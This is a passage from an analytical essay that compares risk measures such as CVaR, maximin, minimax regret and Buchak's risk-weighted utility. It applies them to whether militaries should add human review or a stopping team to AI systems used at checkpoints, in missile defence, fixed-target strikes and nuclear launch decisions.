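When a is 1.5, the AI still causes less harm (4.5 compared with 5.2), but when a is 2, it causes more (26 compared with 9). The two are equal when a is about 1.57, where doubling the errors in a month roughly triples the harm. Planners can then debate whether a month with twice as many wrongful shootings would be three times as bad.

The main difficulty is choosing the curve. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that adjusting costs until a robot behaves cautiously can turn into "cost function hacking". A curve that explains caution about small losses can also imply absurd caution about large ones. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, considers someone who would always refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, however rich they were. If a curved utility function fully explains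 this, then once that person is about $2,000 richer, an extra dollar must be worth at most 0.2% of what it is worth to them now.

### Why variance is a poor measure of danger

A planner could instead penalise unpredictability by adding a multiple of the variance to the average loss:

E[L] + β × Var[L]

Variance increases with unusually good outcomes as well as unusually bad ones, so penalizing it can lead to absurd choices. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a robot has two controllers and faces four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's losses under the four disturbances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is better under one disturbance and equal under the rest. But if the robot minimizes the mean loss plus β times the variance, with β set to 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so the robot picks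 the second.

Variance also can't distinguish the checkpoint AI from the alternative AI described earlier. Both have the same average and variance, but the alternative's worst months are less than half as bad.

### Averaging the worst months

Banks long relied on value at risk (VaR), the loss that results exceed no more than a stated share of the time:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α

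With α at 1%, the AI's VaR is 1,000 errors, because 99% of its months are no worse than that. The guards' VaR is about 3,100. A planner using this measure would choose the AI without taking into account the month with 50,000 errors.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the losses in the tail instead. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimise it while calculating VaR at the same time. Their formula, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives it, is

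CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α

For the AI at 1%, setting t to 1,000 gives 1,000 + (0.01 × 49,000)/0.01 = 50,000. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) recommends CVaR for models built from separate scenarios, like this one, because it accounts for losses beyond VaR. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

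CVaR alone takes no account of the other 99 months. A compromise is to add some multiple λ of it to the average. The guards then score 3,000 + 3,150λ and the AI alone scores 1,490 + 50,000λ. These are equal when

λ = (3,000 − 1,490)/(50,000 − 3,150) ≈ 0.032

Above that, the guards are the better option. Case-by-case review scores 2,566 + 21,000λ. It is better than the AI alone only if λ is above 1,076/29,000, or 0.037, and better than the guards only if λ is below 434/17,850, or 0.024. No λ satisfies both, so review is never the best option, even for an army with no way to stop the AI. The power to stop the AI scores 1,067 + 7,700λ and is better than the guards until λ reaches 1,933/4,550, or about 0.42. With false alarms in 10% of ordinary months, that limit falls to about 0.38.

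One objection is that the 1% cut-off is arbitrary. At 5%, the AI's CVaR falls to 1,000 + (0.01 × 49,000)/0.05 = 10,800, because the tail now includes four ordinary months for each month with the fault. The guards then need a λ above about 0.2 to beat the AI alone. Majumdar and Pavone propose mixing several cut-offs. They list six conditions that they think any sensible measure of a robot's risk should meet, such as never rating an option as riskier when its losses are smaller in every situation. Every measure that meets all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different cut-offs. Mixing cut-offs removes the sudden boundary, but someone still has to choose the weights.

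A second problem is that CVaR depends on the part of the distribution people know least about. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change it by any amount. Suppose one fault in a hundred starts a war whose harm equals that of 100 million errors. Such a war would start in only one month in 10,000, but it would raise the AI's 1% CVaR from 50,000 to about 1.05 million. Plain averages have the same weakness, and the AI's would rise from 1,490 to about 11,500. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some people consider this sensitivity an advantage. That seems right, because a safety measure should change substantially when someone discovers a possible war. But this sensitivity also means that a precise CVaR for a weapon probably implies more certainty than people have.

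### Limiting the chance of disaster

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for investors who care most about survival. As *Comment* (2009), a note on this "safety-first" rule, describes it, the investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster:

minimise P(L ≥ d)

where d is the loss that counts as a disaster. A common variant sets a cap instead, accepts any option that meets it and then picks the one with the lowest average.

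If 10,000 errors in a month is a disaster, the AI alone has a 1% chance of one, while the guards and the stopping team have almost none. Roy's rule therefore excludes the AI alone. A 0.5% cap on the chance of disaster would also exclude it, but a 1% cap would allow it. If the army lowered the disaster threshold, d, to 5,000 errors, the stopping team would also have a 1% chance of disaster and would fail the 0.5% cap.

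According to *risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability*, Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a large loss when only the average and the standard deviation σ are known:

P(L ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(d − E[L])²

For the AI, this gives an upper bound of 4,900²/8,510², or about 33%, which is safe but very loose, since the true figure is 1%.

A rule like this suits losses that either happen or don't, such as a collision or a bankruptcy. Majumdar and Pavone point out that the rule does not distinguish between losses beyond the threshold. An AI that made 50,000 errors in its bad month would score the same as one that made 10,001.

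### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Abraham Wald, a statistician, made this idea central to his theory of decisions in the 1940s. For losses, the rule is

minimise max L

It selects the guards, at about 3,150 errors, over the AI's 50,000 or the stopping team's 7,700.

This rule ignores how likely the fault is. The planner would choose the guards even if the fault occurred in one month in a billion. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car that had to avoid any chance of a crash would never leave the garage. The planner still has to judge probabilities to use the rule. There is a tiny chance that the guards will get all 100,000 decisions wrong, so if the planner counts every possible outcome, all the options have the same worst case. The planner can only choose between them by leaving out outcomes that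 seem too unlikely.

Defenders of maximin can reply that it is meant for situations where nobody can estimate the probabilities, or where any loss would be unbearable. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone with barely enough to live on, who might reasonably refuse any bet that could lose money. An army whose guards already make 3,000 errors a month isn't in that position.

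Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also counts missed opportunities. An option's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the loss of the best available option in that situation. The planner chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

In an ordinary month, the guards make 2,000 more errors than the AI, so their regret is 2,000. In the month with the fault, they have no regret, while the AI alone has 47,000 and the stopping team 4,700. Minimax regret therefore also selects the guards. But if daily samples let the team stop the AI after one day, the team's worst month has about 4,600 errors and its regret falls to 1,600. Minimax regret then selects the stopping team, although maximin still selects the guards.

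Adding an option that the army would reject can change the result. Suppose the army is also offered an older AI that makes 4,000 errors in an ordinary month but only 2,500 when the fault's trigger is present. Its maximum regret is 3,000, higher than that of the guards or the faster stopping team, so the army rejects it. But having it available raises the faster stopping team's regret in the fault month to 4,600 − 2,500 = 2,100, while the guards' maximum stays at 2,000, so the army would switch from the stopping team to the guards. That would be hard to explain to a parliament, although a defender could say that regret does depend on what else was possible.

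### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2012) argues that people taking risks have to judge how much they value each outcome, how likely it is, and how far they will risk something worse for the chance of something better. She thinks expected utility leaves out the third judgement, on which reasonable people can differ.

Her rule orders the outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

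REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's example of a cautious person uses r(p) = p². Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982. Quiggin meant it to describe how people choose, while Buchak uses it to describe how they may rationally choose.

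With utility as minus the number of errors and r(p) = pᵏ, the AI alone scores

−50,000 + 0.99ᵏ × 49,000

The guards score −3,000 if their small chance variation is left out. The two are equal when 0.99ᵏ = 47,000/49,000, so

k = ln(0.9592)/ln(0.99) ≈ 4.1

A larger k favours the guards. When k is a whole number, this score is the expected result of the worst of k independent months. With k = 2, the value Buchak usually uses for a cautious person, the AI scores −1,975, so that person would still choose the AI. To prefer the guards, a planner would have to judge the AI by roughly the worst of five months.

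A very large k brings the rule close to maximin. Easwaran shows that a rule can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still take the other outcomes into account. Unlike ordinary maximin, his version ranks an option higher if it improves some outcomes and worsens none.

### One threshold in different units

CVaR and Buchak's rule reach their thresholds at the same weight on the month with the fault. If a planner gives that month a weight of q instead of its 1% probability, the AI alone scores 1,000 + 49,000q errors, which reaches 3,000 when q is 4.1%. CVaR gives the month that weight when λ is 0.032, since (0.01 + 0.032)/1.032 is about 4.1%, and Buchak's rule does so when k is 4.1, since 1 − 0.99⁴·¹ is also about 4.1%.

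Majumdar and Pavone describe a general version of this result, in which a large family of cautious measures, including CVaR, amounts to calculating the average loss with the most pessimistic probabilities in some set. If the army thinks the fault might well occur in one month in 20, it doesn't need a special rule to choose the guards over the AI alone, because the guards already have the lower expected loss. A year without the fault is still consistent with a monthly rate as high as 22%, so better evidence about the fault could matter more than the choice of rule.

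Buchak denies that her cautious person is a pessimist. Two planners can agree that the probability of the bad month is exactly 1% and still differ in how much they care about it. A planner who both raises the probability to be safe and gives the worst outcome extra weight may count the same worry twice. The planner would still choose the AI after raising the probability from 1% to 3% and using expected loss, or after keeping it at 1% and using a k of 2. With a probability of 3% and a k of 2, the fault gets a weight of 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, and the planner would choose the guards.

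The power to stop the system leaves much less for the rule to decide:

| Rule | Guards beat the AI alone | Guards beat the AI with a power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | never | never |
| Harm growing as Lᵃ | a above 1.57 | a above 4.9 |
| Average plus λ × 1% CVaR | λ above 0.032 | λ above 0.42 |
| Buchak's rule with pᵏ | k above 4.1 | k above 35 |
| Roy's rule, disaster at 10,000 errors | always | roughly equal |
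| Minimax regret | always | always, if stopping takes three days |
| Maximin | always | always |

To prefer the guards to an AI that people can stop, a planner would have to treat a month that occurs 1% of the time as if it occurred about 30% of the time. Moderately cautious planners with quite different rules should therefore all choose the AI, provided that the team can stop it within three days.

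### What repetition averages out

Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma calculates that the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a less than 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth they might reach during the series must also refuse the series.

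Buchak's rule can justify the colleague's answer, which was to refuse one bet but accept a hundred. With r(p) = p² and money valued at face value, one bet scores −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, while a hundred together score about 4,005. As the number of independent bets grows, the score per bet approaches the bet's average payoff. Thoma objects that people face risky choices all their lives, so if they plan for the long run, Buchak's rule gives almost the same advice as expected utility. If they take each choice separately, the advice depends on how they happened to divide up the problem.

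At the checkpoints, a planner with a k of 5 chooses the guards when judging one month at a time, but chooses the AI when judging the ten-year total. Over ten years, the AI would need at least five faults to do worse than the guards, and the chance of that is 0.7%. For the planner to choose the guards on the ten-year total, k would have to be about 150.

That calculation assumes that faults in different months are independent. If there were a 1% chance that the software had a flaw that nobody ever fixed, either every month would go wrong or none would. Ten years would then be the same gamble as one month on a larger scale, and the threshold would stay at 4.1. The calculation also assumes that only the total matters. If 50,000 errors in one month would overwhelm the hospitals, later months with few errors could not make up for the resulting deaths.

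Adding checkpoints doesn't help either. With 2,000 of them, the guards' monthly total would vary less relative to its size, because their errors are independent. But the AI's errors in a bad month would double to 100,000, and a bad month would be just as likely. Samuelson likewise points out that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. In his view, each owner's risk falls mainly when the same ships are divided among more owners.

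An army could do something similar by dividing its checkpoints among ten different AI systems. If each had an independent 1% chance of a fault, the average would still be 1,490 errors, but the 1% CVaR would fall from 50,000 to about 8,000. The rule would then favor the guards only if λ were above about 0.31, compared with 0.032 before. All of this benefit depends on the faults being independent, and systems trained on similar data may share faults.

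### Losses that end the sequence

Repeating a favourable bet helps only those who can keep betting. Samuelson observes that a casino has the odds in its favour but can never be sure that a run of bad luck won't bankrupt it.

If every fault led to a defeat the army couldn't recover from, the army would have a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of lasting ten years. If one fault in ten did so, the chance would be 89%. A ten-year average would be misleading in either case, because it includes savings from months the army might never reach.

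A planner can handle this with expected loss by putting a figure on the final loss. The AI alone avoids an average of 1,510 errors a month, and the fault occurs once in a hundred months. That advantage disappears if the defeat that follows each fault is as bad as 1,510/0.01, or 151,000, additional errors. A planner who thinks a lost war is far worse than that can choose the guards without being risk-averse. The rule matters more when people can't agree on a figure, or when they think no number of avoided errors could make up for the loss.

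### Changing the plan partway through

Rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can also contradict themselves over time. Suppose an army will accept an AI only if the worst two-thirds of its possible results average no more than 3,000 errors. The next month is equally likely to be warm or cold, and each case has three equally likely results:

- **Warm:** 4,000, 2,000 or 2,000 errors
- **Cold:** 5,000, 1,000 or 1,000 errors

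If the army learns that the month will be warm, the worst two of the three results average 3,000, so it accepts the AI. It also accepts the AI if it learns that the month will be cold, because the worst two results are then 5,000 and 1,000, which also average 3,000. Before it sees the forecast, the worst four of the six results are 5,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 2,000. These average 3,250, so it rejects the AI, even though it would accept it after seeing either forecast.

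Other rules have similar problems. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) gives an example that uses a limit on variance and also mentions limits on the probability of disaster. The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that someone who follows Buchak's rule may turn down free information, even if offered a small reward to accept it, because they expect it to change their later choice.

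*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two ways to avoid this problem. One is to fix the whole plan at the start and never revise it. The other is to apply the rule one step at a time, working backwards from the end. Using the second method, the army in the example would first score the warm and cold months separately, at 3,000 each, and then apply the rule to those two scores. It would get 3,000 again and accept the AI both before and after the forecast.

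The stepwise score is consistent but hard to interpret, since no one would naturally care about the worst two-thirds of the worst two-thirds. Majumdar and Pavone admit this drawback but still favour the score. Shapiro and Li report that, within a broad class of cautious measures, only the average and the worst case give the same answer whether a planner applies them once to the whole or step by step.

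Buchak's reply to Briggs also depends on whether people can commit to a plan. If they can, they should choose the best plan at the outset and keep to it, and they will not end up with something worse than another plan they could have followed. If they can't, the better plan was never available, because their later selves would have abandoned it. Buchak compares this to two people who each act sensibly and still get a result that both dislike.

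An army can commit itself better than most individuals can, through standing orders that set which rule applies and for how long. But it should be careful about what it fixes, because an order never to revise the plan would make the army consistent but prevent anyone from responding if the fault turned out to be more common than expected.

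## When giving up average accuracy is justified

An army that writes a decision rule into its standing orders still has to defend the rule to the people it harms. Having people review every AI decision at the checkpoints adds a net 1,380 errors in an ordinary month and prevents 29,000 in a month with the shared fault. The fault occurs in one month out of a hundred, so the monthly averages are about 1,370 scattered errors added and 290 fault-month errors prevented.

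Investigators could identify the people harmed by human review from records of the 1,980 decisions a month in which a reviewer overruled the AI when it was right. Most of these decisions would delay a driver by ten minutes, but some could end with a family shot dead or an attacker let through. The army would have to tell the relatives that the AI was right and that a reviewer overruled it under a policy meant to guard against a disaster that hadn't happened. The people whom review protects matter just as much, but nobody can identify them in advance.

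On these figures, the army can justify the exchange only if it treats an error in the disaster as about 4.7 times as bad as the same error on its own.

### A hundred deaths together or a hundred apart

It makes no difference to the person who dies how many others die the same day. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of research in economics and psychology, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) compare risks with the same expected number of deaths. They call a risk more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. Someone who prefers the narrower spread is catastrophe-averse, and someone who prefers the wider one is catastrophe-accepting.

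It can make sense either to spread a risk or to concentrate it. The US president and vice-president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which, and thought they should fly together. Each has a one-in-four chance of dying either way. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn, whereas if they fly together, they will probably all live, and if they die, almost nobody will be left to mourn them.

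These cases differ in what else depends on the victims, and the main arguments for being especially averse to disasters also concern effects beyond the deaths.

A large enough loss damages the institutions that people need in order to recover. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would address the one-in-a-million risk first, because losing two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

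A disaster can also escalate. A neighbouring state might enter a war over one strike that killed a hundred civilians, but probably not over a hundred separate deaths at checkpoints. Some disasters, such as a lost war, are irreversible too.

Finally, the army may be wrong about how often the machine fails. Counting errors alone, reviewing every decision would prevent more errors than it added if the fault occurred in more than about 4.5% of months. A fault that frequent would still have a 57% chance of not appearing during a year's trial. But the AI may have no such fault, in which case review would lower accuracy every month with no benefit.

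These are good reasons to fear a disaster, but they don't show that a life is worth more when others are lost at the same time. They concern harms and probabilities that a simple count of deaths leaves out. An army can include these in its estimates directly, so it has less reason to add a further penalty for the size of a disaster.

### Equal lives and equal risks

Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it is neutral about whether people die together or separately. A planner who departs from this neutrality will accept more total deaths in some cases. Suppose the planner scores an accident that kills N people as N to the power of 1.2. A hundred deaths in one accident then count as about 251, while deaths in separate accidents count as one each. The planner would accept 250 separate deaths to prevent the single accident, even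 though 150 more people would die.

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff criticised formulas of this kind in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). Many proposals scored an accident that killed N people as N to the power of α, usually with α above 1. Drawing on several empirical studies, they argued that no function of the death toll alone had enough justification, partly because accidents are also signals of future trouble. This applies well to shared faults. A formula based on the death toll would give a drone accident that killed three people the same score whether the cause was that drone's motor or its software. But the other drones may be fine after a motor failure, while a software fault makes every drone with that software suspect.

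The decision analyst Ralph Keeney found a different difficulty in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), where he proved that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with a preference for spreading risk equally. For example, if two people face independent risks that add up to 20%, the army can either divide the risk equally or put it all on one of them. Dividing it equally creates a 1% chance that both are harmed, while putting it all on one person removes that chance.

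| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% risk | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| One has a 20% risk, the other none | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 whether two people share the risk equally or one person bears all of it. If their risks are independent and equal to p₁ and p₂, the chance that both die is p₁ × p₂, which for a fixed total is largest when the risks are equal. Sharing the risk fairly therefore makes it more likely that both people die, and also more likely that neither does. A planner who insists on ruling out two deaths has to put the whole risk on one person.

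Keeney's proof assumes that individual risks are independent, but a shared fault makes them dependent. Rheinberger and Treich report later work that extends the conflict to dependent risks, provided that moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one doesn't make their risks less correlated. But an army can sometimes reduce the correlation without moving any risk. If two people each face a 10% risk of death from the same software fault, there is a 10% chance that both die. If the army gives them different systems, each with an independent 10% risk of a fatal fault, that chance falls to 1%, and neither person's risk changes. Keeney's result is therefore a weak objection to using varied systems.

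This objection is more serious for human review, which does change who is at risk. If most of the reviewers' wrong overrides involve drivers who look foreign to them or carry unusual loads, those drivers bear the added risk of a measure that protects everyone from the fault. An army that accepts lower average accuracy should find out whom the additional errors harm.

### What people choose when asked

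In 1975 the US nuclear regulator wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Most surveys since then have found the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people accepting catastrophe, three show aversion to it, and three are mixed.

In one of these surveys, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, and more than 70% chose to reduce those that kill one person.

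Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott presented contrary evidence in an early reply to Keeney, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982). They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unnamed person in a group and a small independent risk of death for everyone in it. With a group of 100, each person's risk would be 1%, which leaves about a 26% chance that two or more die. Of the 118 people, 100 preferred the certain single death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 out of 53 preferred to share the risk.

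People's willingness to risk a severe outcome also depends on wording and context. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose to gamble on saving everyone when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 28% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. One study found that people were strongly averse to catastrophe in choices about nuclear accidents, while another found that people accepted it in choices about road accidents.

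These surveys are weak evidence about what an army should do, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. People may accept catastrophes because they think it unfair to doom a few individuals, which is a moral view that planners should take seriously. Or they may stop feeling the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, which is a bias to correct. Rheinberger and Treich can't say which explanation dominates, and they conclude that it is unclear whether society is, or should be, averse to catastrophe. Still, the surveys weaken the case of an army that justifies giving up more average accuracy by saying the public demands it.

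### How regulators have drawn the line

Safety regulators have had to turn this argument into numbers. Many use a frequency–number curve, which plots how often accidents at a site kill at least n people. They compare it with a limit line:

F(n) ≤ C / n^α

Here F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the line has a slope of −α, and C sets its height. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a slope of −1 risk-neutral, because an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. The Dutch criterion for hazardous sites had a slope of −2, so such an accident had to be a hundred times rarer.

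Britain's limit started as a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors and since withdrawn, treated that point as part of a line with a slope of −1. The table extends both lines.

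| Accident kills at least | British line, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 50 people | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than the British one for accidents that kill ten people and 10,000 times stricter for those that kill 1,000. But the two lines had different purposes. The British line marks intolerable risk, while Dutch authorities could allow a site to exceed the Dutch line if they gave reasons.

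Neither country settled the ethics. The British figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as burst dams, and that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war. The withdrawn guidance favoured judging sites by their expected number of deaths, because research had questioned giving extra weight to the scale of an accident. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgements about the cost of safety should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

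Dutch law no longer prescribes the calculated curve for the risk to groups. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a national network of safety experts, explains in *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) that officials and citizens found the curve hard to relate to. *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* (Post, 2023) dates the change to 1 January 2024. Planners now start from "attention areas", the zones around a hazard where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The risk to groups still counts, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020).

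Limit lines also have a logical problem. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that they can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. For example, suppose one site has a one-in-4,900 chance each year of an accident that kills exactly 50 people, and no other risk. It breaches the British line, although its expected deaths are only about 0.01 a year. A second site stays just below the line for every death toll up to 1,000, so it passes, but its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, about seven times as many. Evans and Verlander would minimise the expected harm instead.

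A curve could still help an army see how its risks are distributed, as long as the army draws one curve for all the systems that share a fault. Drawing a separate curve for each drone in a fleet would hide the risk posed by the software they share.

### Four conditions for accepting an accuracy cost

The ethical arguments don't justify a fixed premium for preventing disasters, but they do suggest what an army should establish before it accepts more ordinary errors:

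1. Severe errors are plausible and shared. There is a known way for one flaw to cause many grave errors, or a single error that nobody can undo.
2. People catch a measured share of those errors. The measurement has to cover grave errors in particular, under realistic conditions.
3. The accuracy cost is known and bounded. The army knows how many right decisions people will spoil and how much harm that does, and it has limited the harm, for instance by having people review only decisions to shoot.
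4. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

Reviewing every checkpoint decision fails the fourth condition. A team that can stop the AI within three days and raises a false alarm in 10% of ordinary months adds about 200 scattered errors a month but prevents about 420. The army can use such a team without deciding whether errors in a disaster should count more than other errors.

The conditions look different for three military decisions.

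| | Missile defence | Strike on a fixed target | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, shared errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured catch rate | Unknown, probably low against ballistic missiles | Unknown but measurable | Unknown and hard to measure |
| Known, bounded accuracy cost | No | Usually small, but unmeasured | Unknown |
| No cheaper safeguard | Doubtful | Partly | Probably |

### Missile defence

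The Patriot batteries used in 2003 ran the same software and their crews had the same training, so the first condition holds. The crews stopped neither of the two mistaken engagements, but two cases are too few to estimate how often crews catch such mistakes.

Lower average accuracy could do severe harm. Suppose people had a 50% chance of blocking each of those two mistakes and a 10% chance of blocking each of Patriot's other nine engagements. On average, they would have saved one aircraft, with one or two people on board. If the other nine targets were real missiles, they would also have let through an average of 0.9 missiles, and one that hit a crowded base could kill dozens.

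The case for having a person approve each shot therefore seems weak against ballistic missiles. It is stronger against ordinary aircraft, which usually leave time for a check. An army could allow automatic fire only at tracks that behave like ballistic missiles, but that wouldn't have saved the F-18, because radar interference had produced a false track of that kind. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor might have saved it, and might reduce accuracy less than having a hurried operator check the same screen.

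### A strike on a fixed target

This decision comes closest of the three to meeting all four conditions. The outdated record behind the Minab strike shows that the first condition holds. Nobody has published how often analysts catch such records, but a test with planted outdated records would measure it.

Delaying a strike on a building for a second check usually does little harm, because the building will usually still be there tomorrow. Delay is more harmful if the enemy is firing from the building or about to move what is inside, since other soldiers or civilians then bear the risk. Using human analysts instead of Maven may not reduce average accuracy at all. In the Pentagon's own data, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven, although recognising an object is a different task from establishing what a building is used for.

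A simpler safeguard could prevent some severe errors. Software could exclude any target whose record is too old, instead of showing an alert that people can ignore. But to catch recent records that are wrong, the army would need people with time to consult other sources. Independently checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets for an hour would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift, which seems a small effort to avoid another error like the one at Minab.

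### Nuclear launch

Launch decisions are so rare that average accuracy means little. The first condition holds because all five false warnings that Petrov faced had the same cause, and a mistaken launch could start a war that nobody could undo.

Reducing expected deaths is reason enough for an army to want a person involved in launch decisions, even if it has no special aversion to catastrophe. Suppose an automatic system had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people, for an expected 1,000 deaths a year. A person who stopped half of the mistaken launches would save an average of 500 lives a year, and one who stopped only a twentieth would still save 50.

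The catch rate is unknown because the three false alarms that officers correctly dismissed are too few to estimate it, and no exercise can fully reproduce the pressure.

The harm from lost accuracy is the hardest of the four to establish. An officer might dismiss a real attack. Retaliation wouldn't stop missiles already in the air, so the main harm would be weaker deterrence, because an enemy who expected hesitation might be more willing to strike. If the officer stops half of the mistaken launches, weaker deterrence would cancel the benefit if it raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly war by one in 200,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people can reasonably disagree about it, and therefore about whether to keep the officer. Forces that can survive a first strike would reduce the harm, because commanders could wait for confirmation and still retaliate.

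More sensors of different kinds would help too, but mainly by giving the officer independent evidence, as the ground radars gave Petrov. The officer's role also has to be limited to vetoing a launch, because if either the officer or the machine could order one alone, adding the officer would make a mistaken launch more likely.
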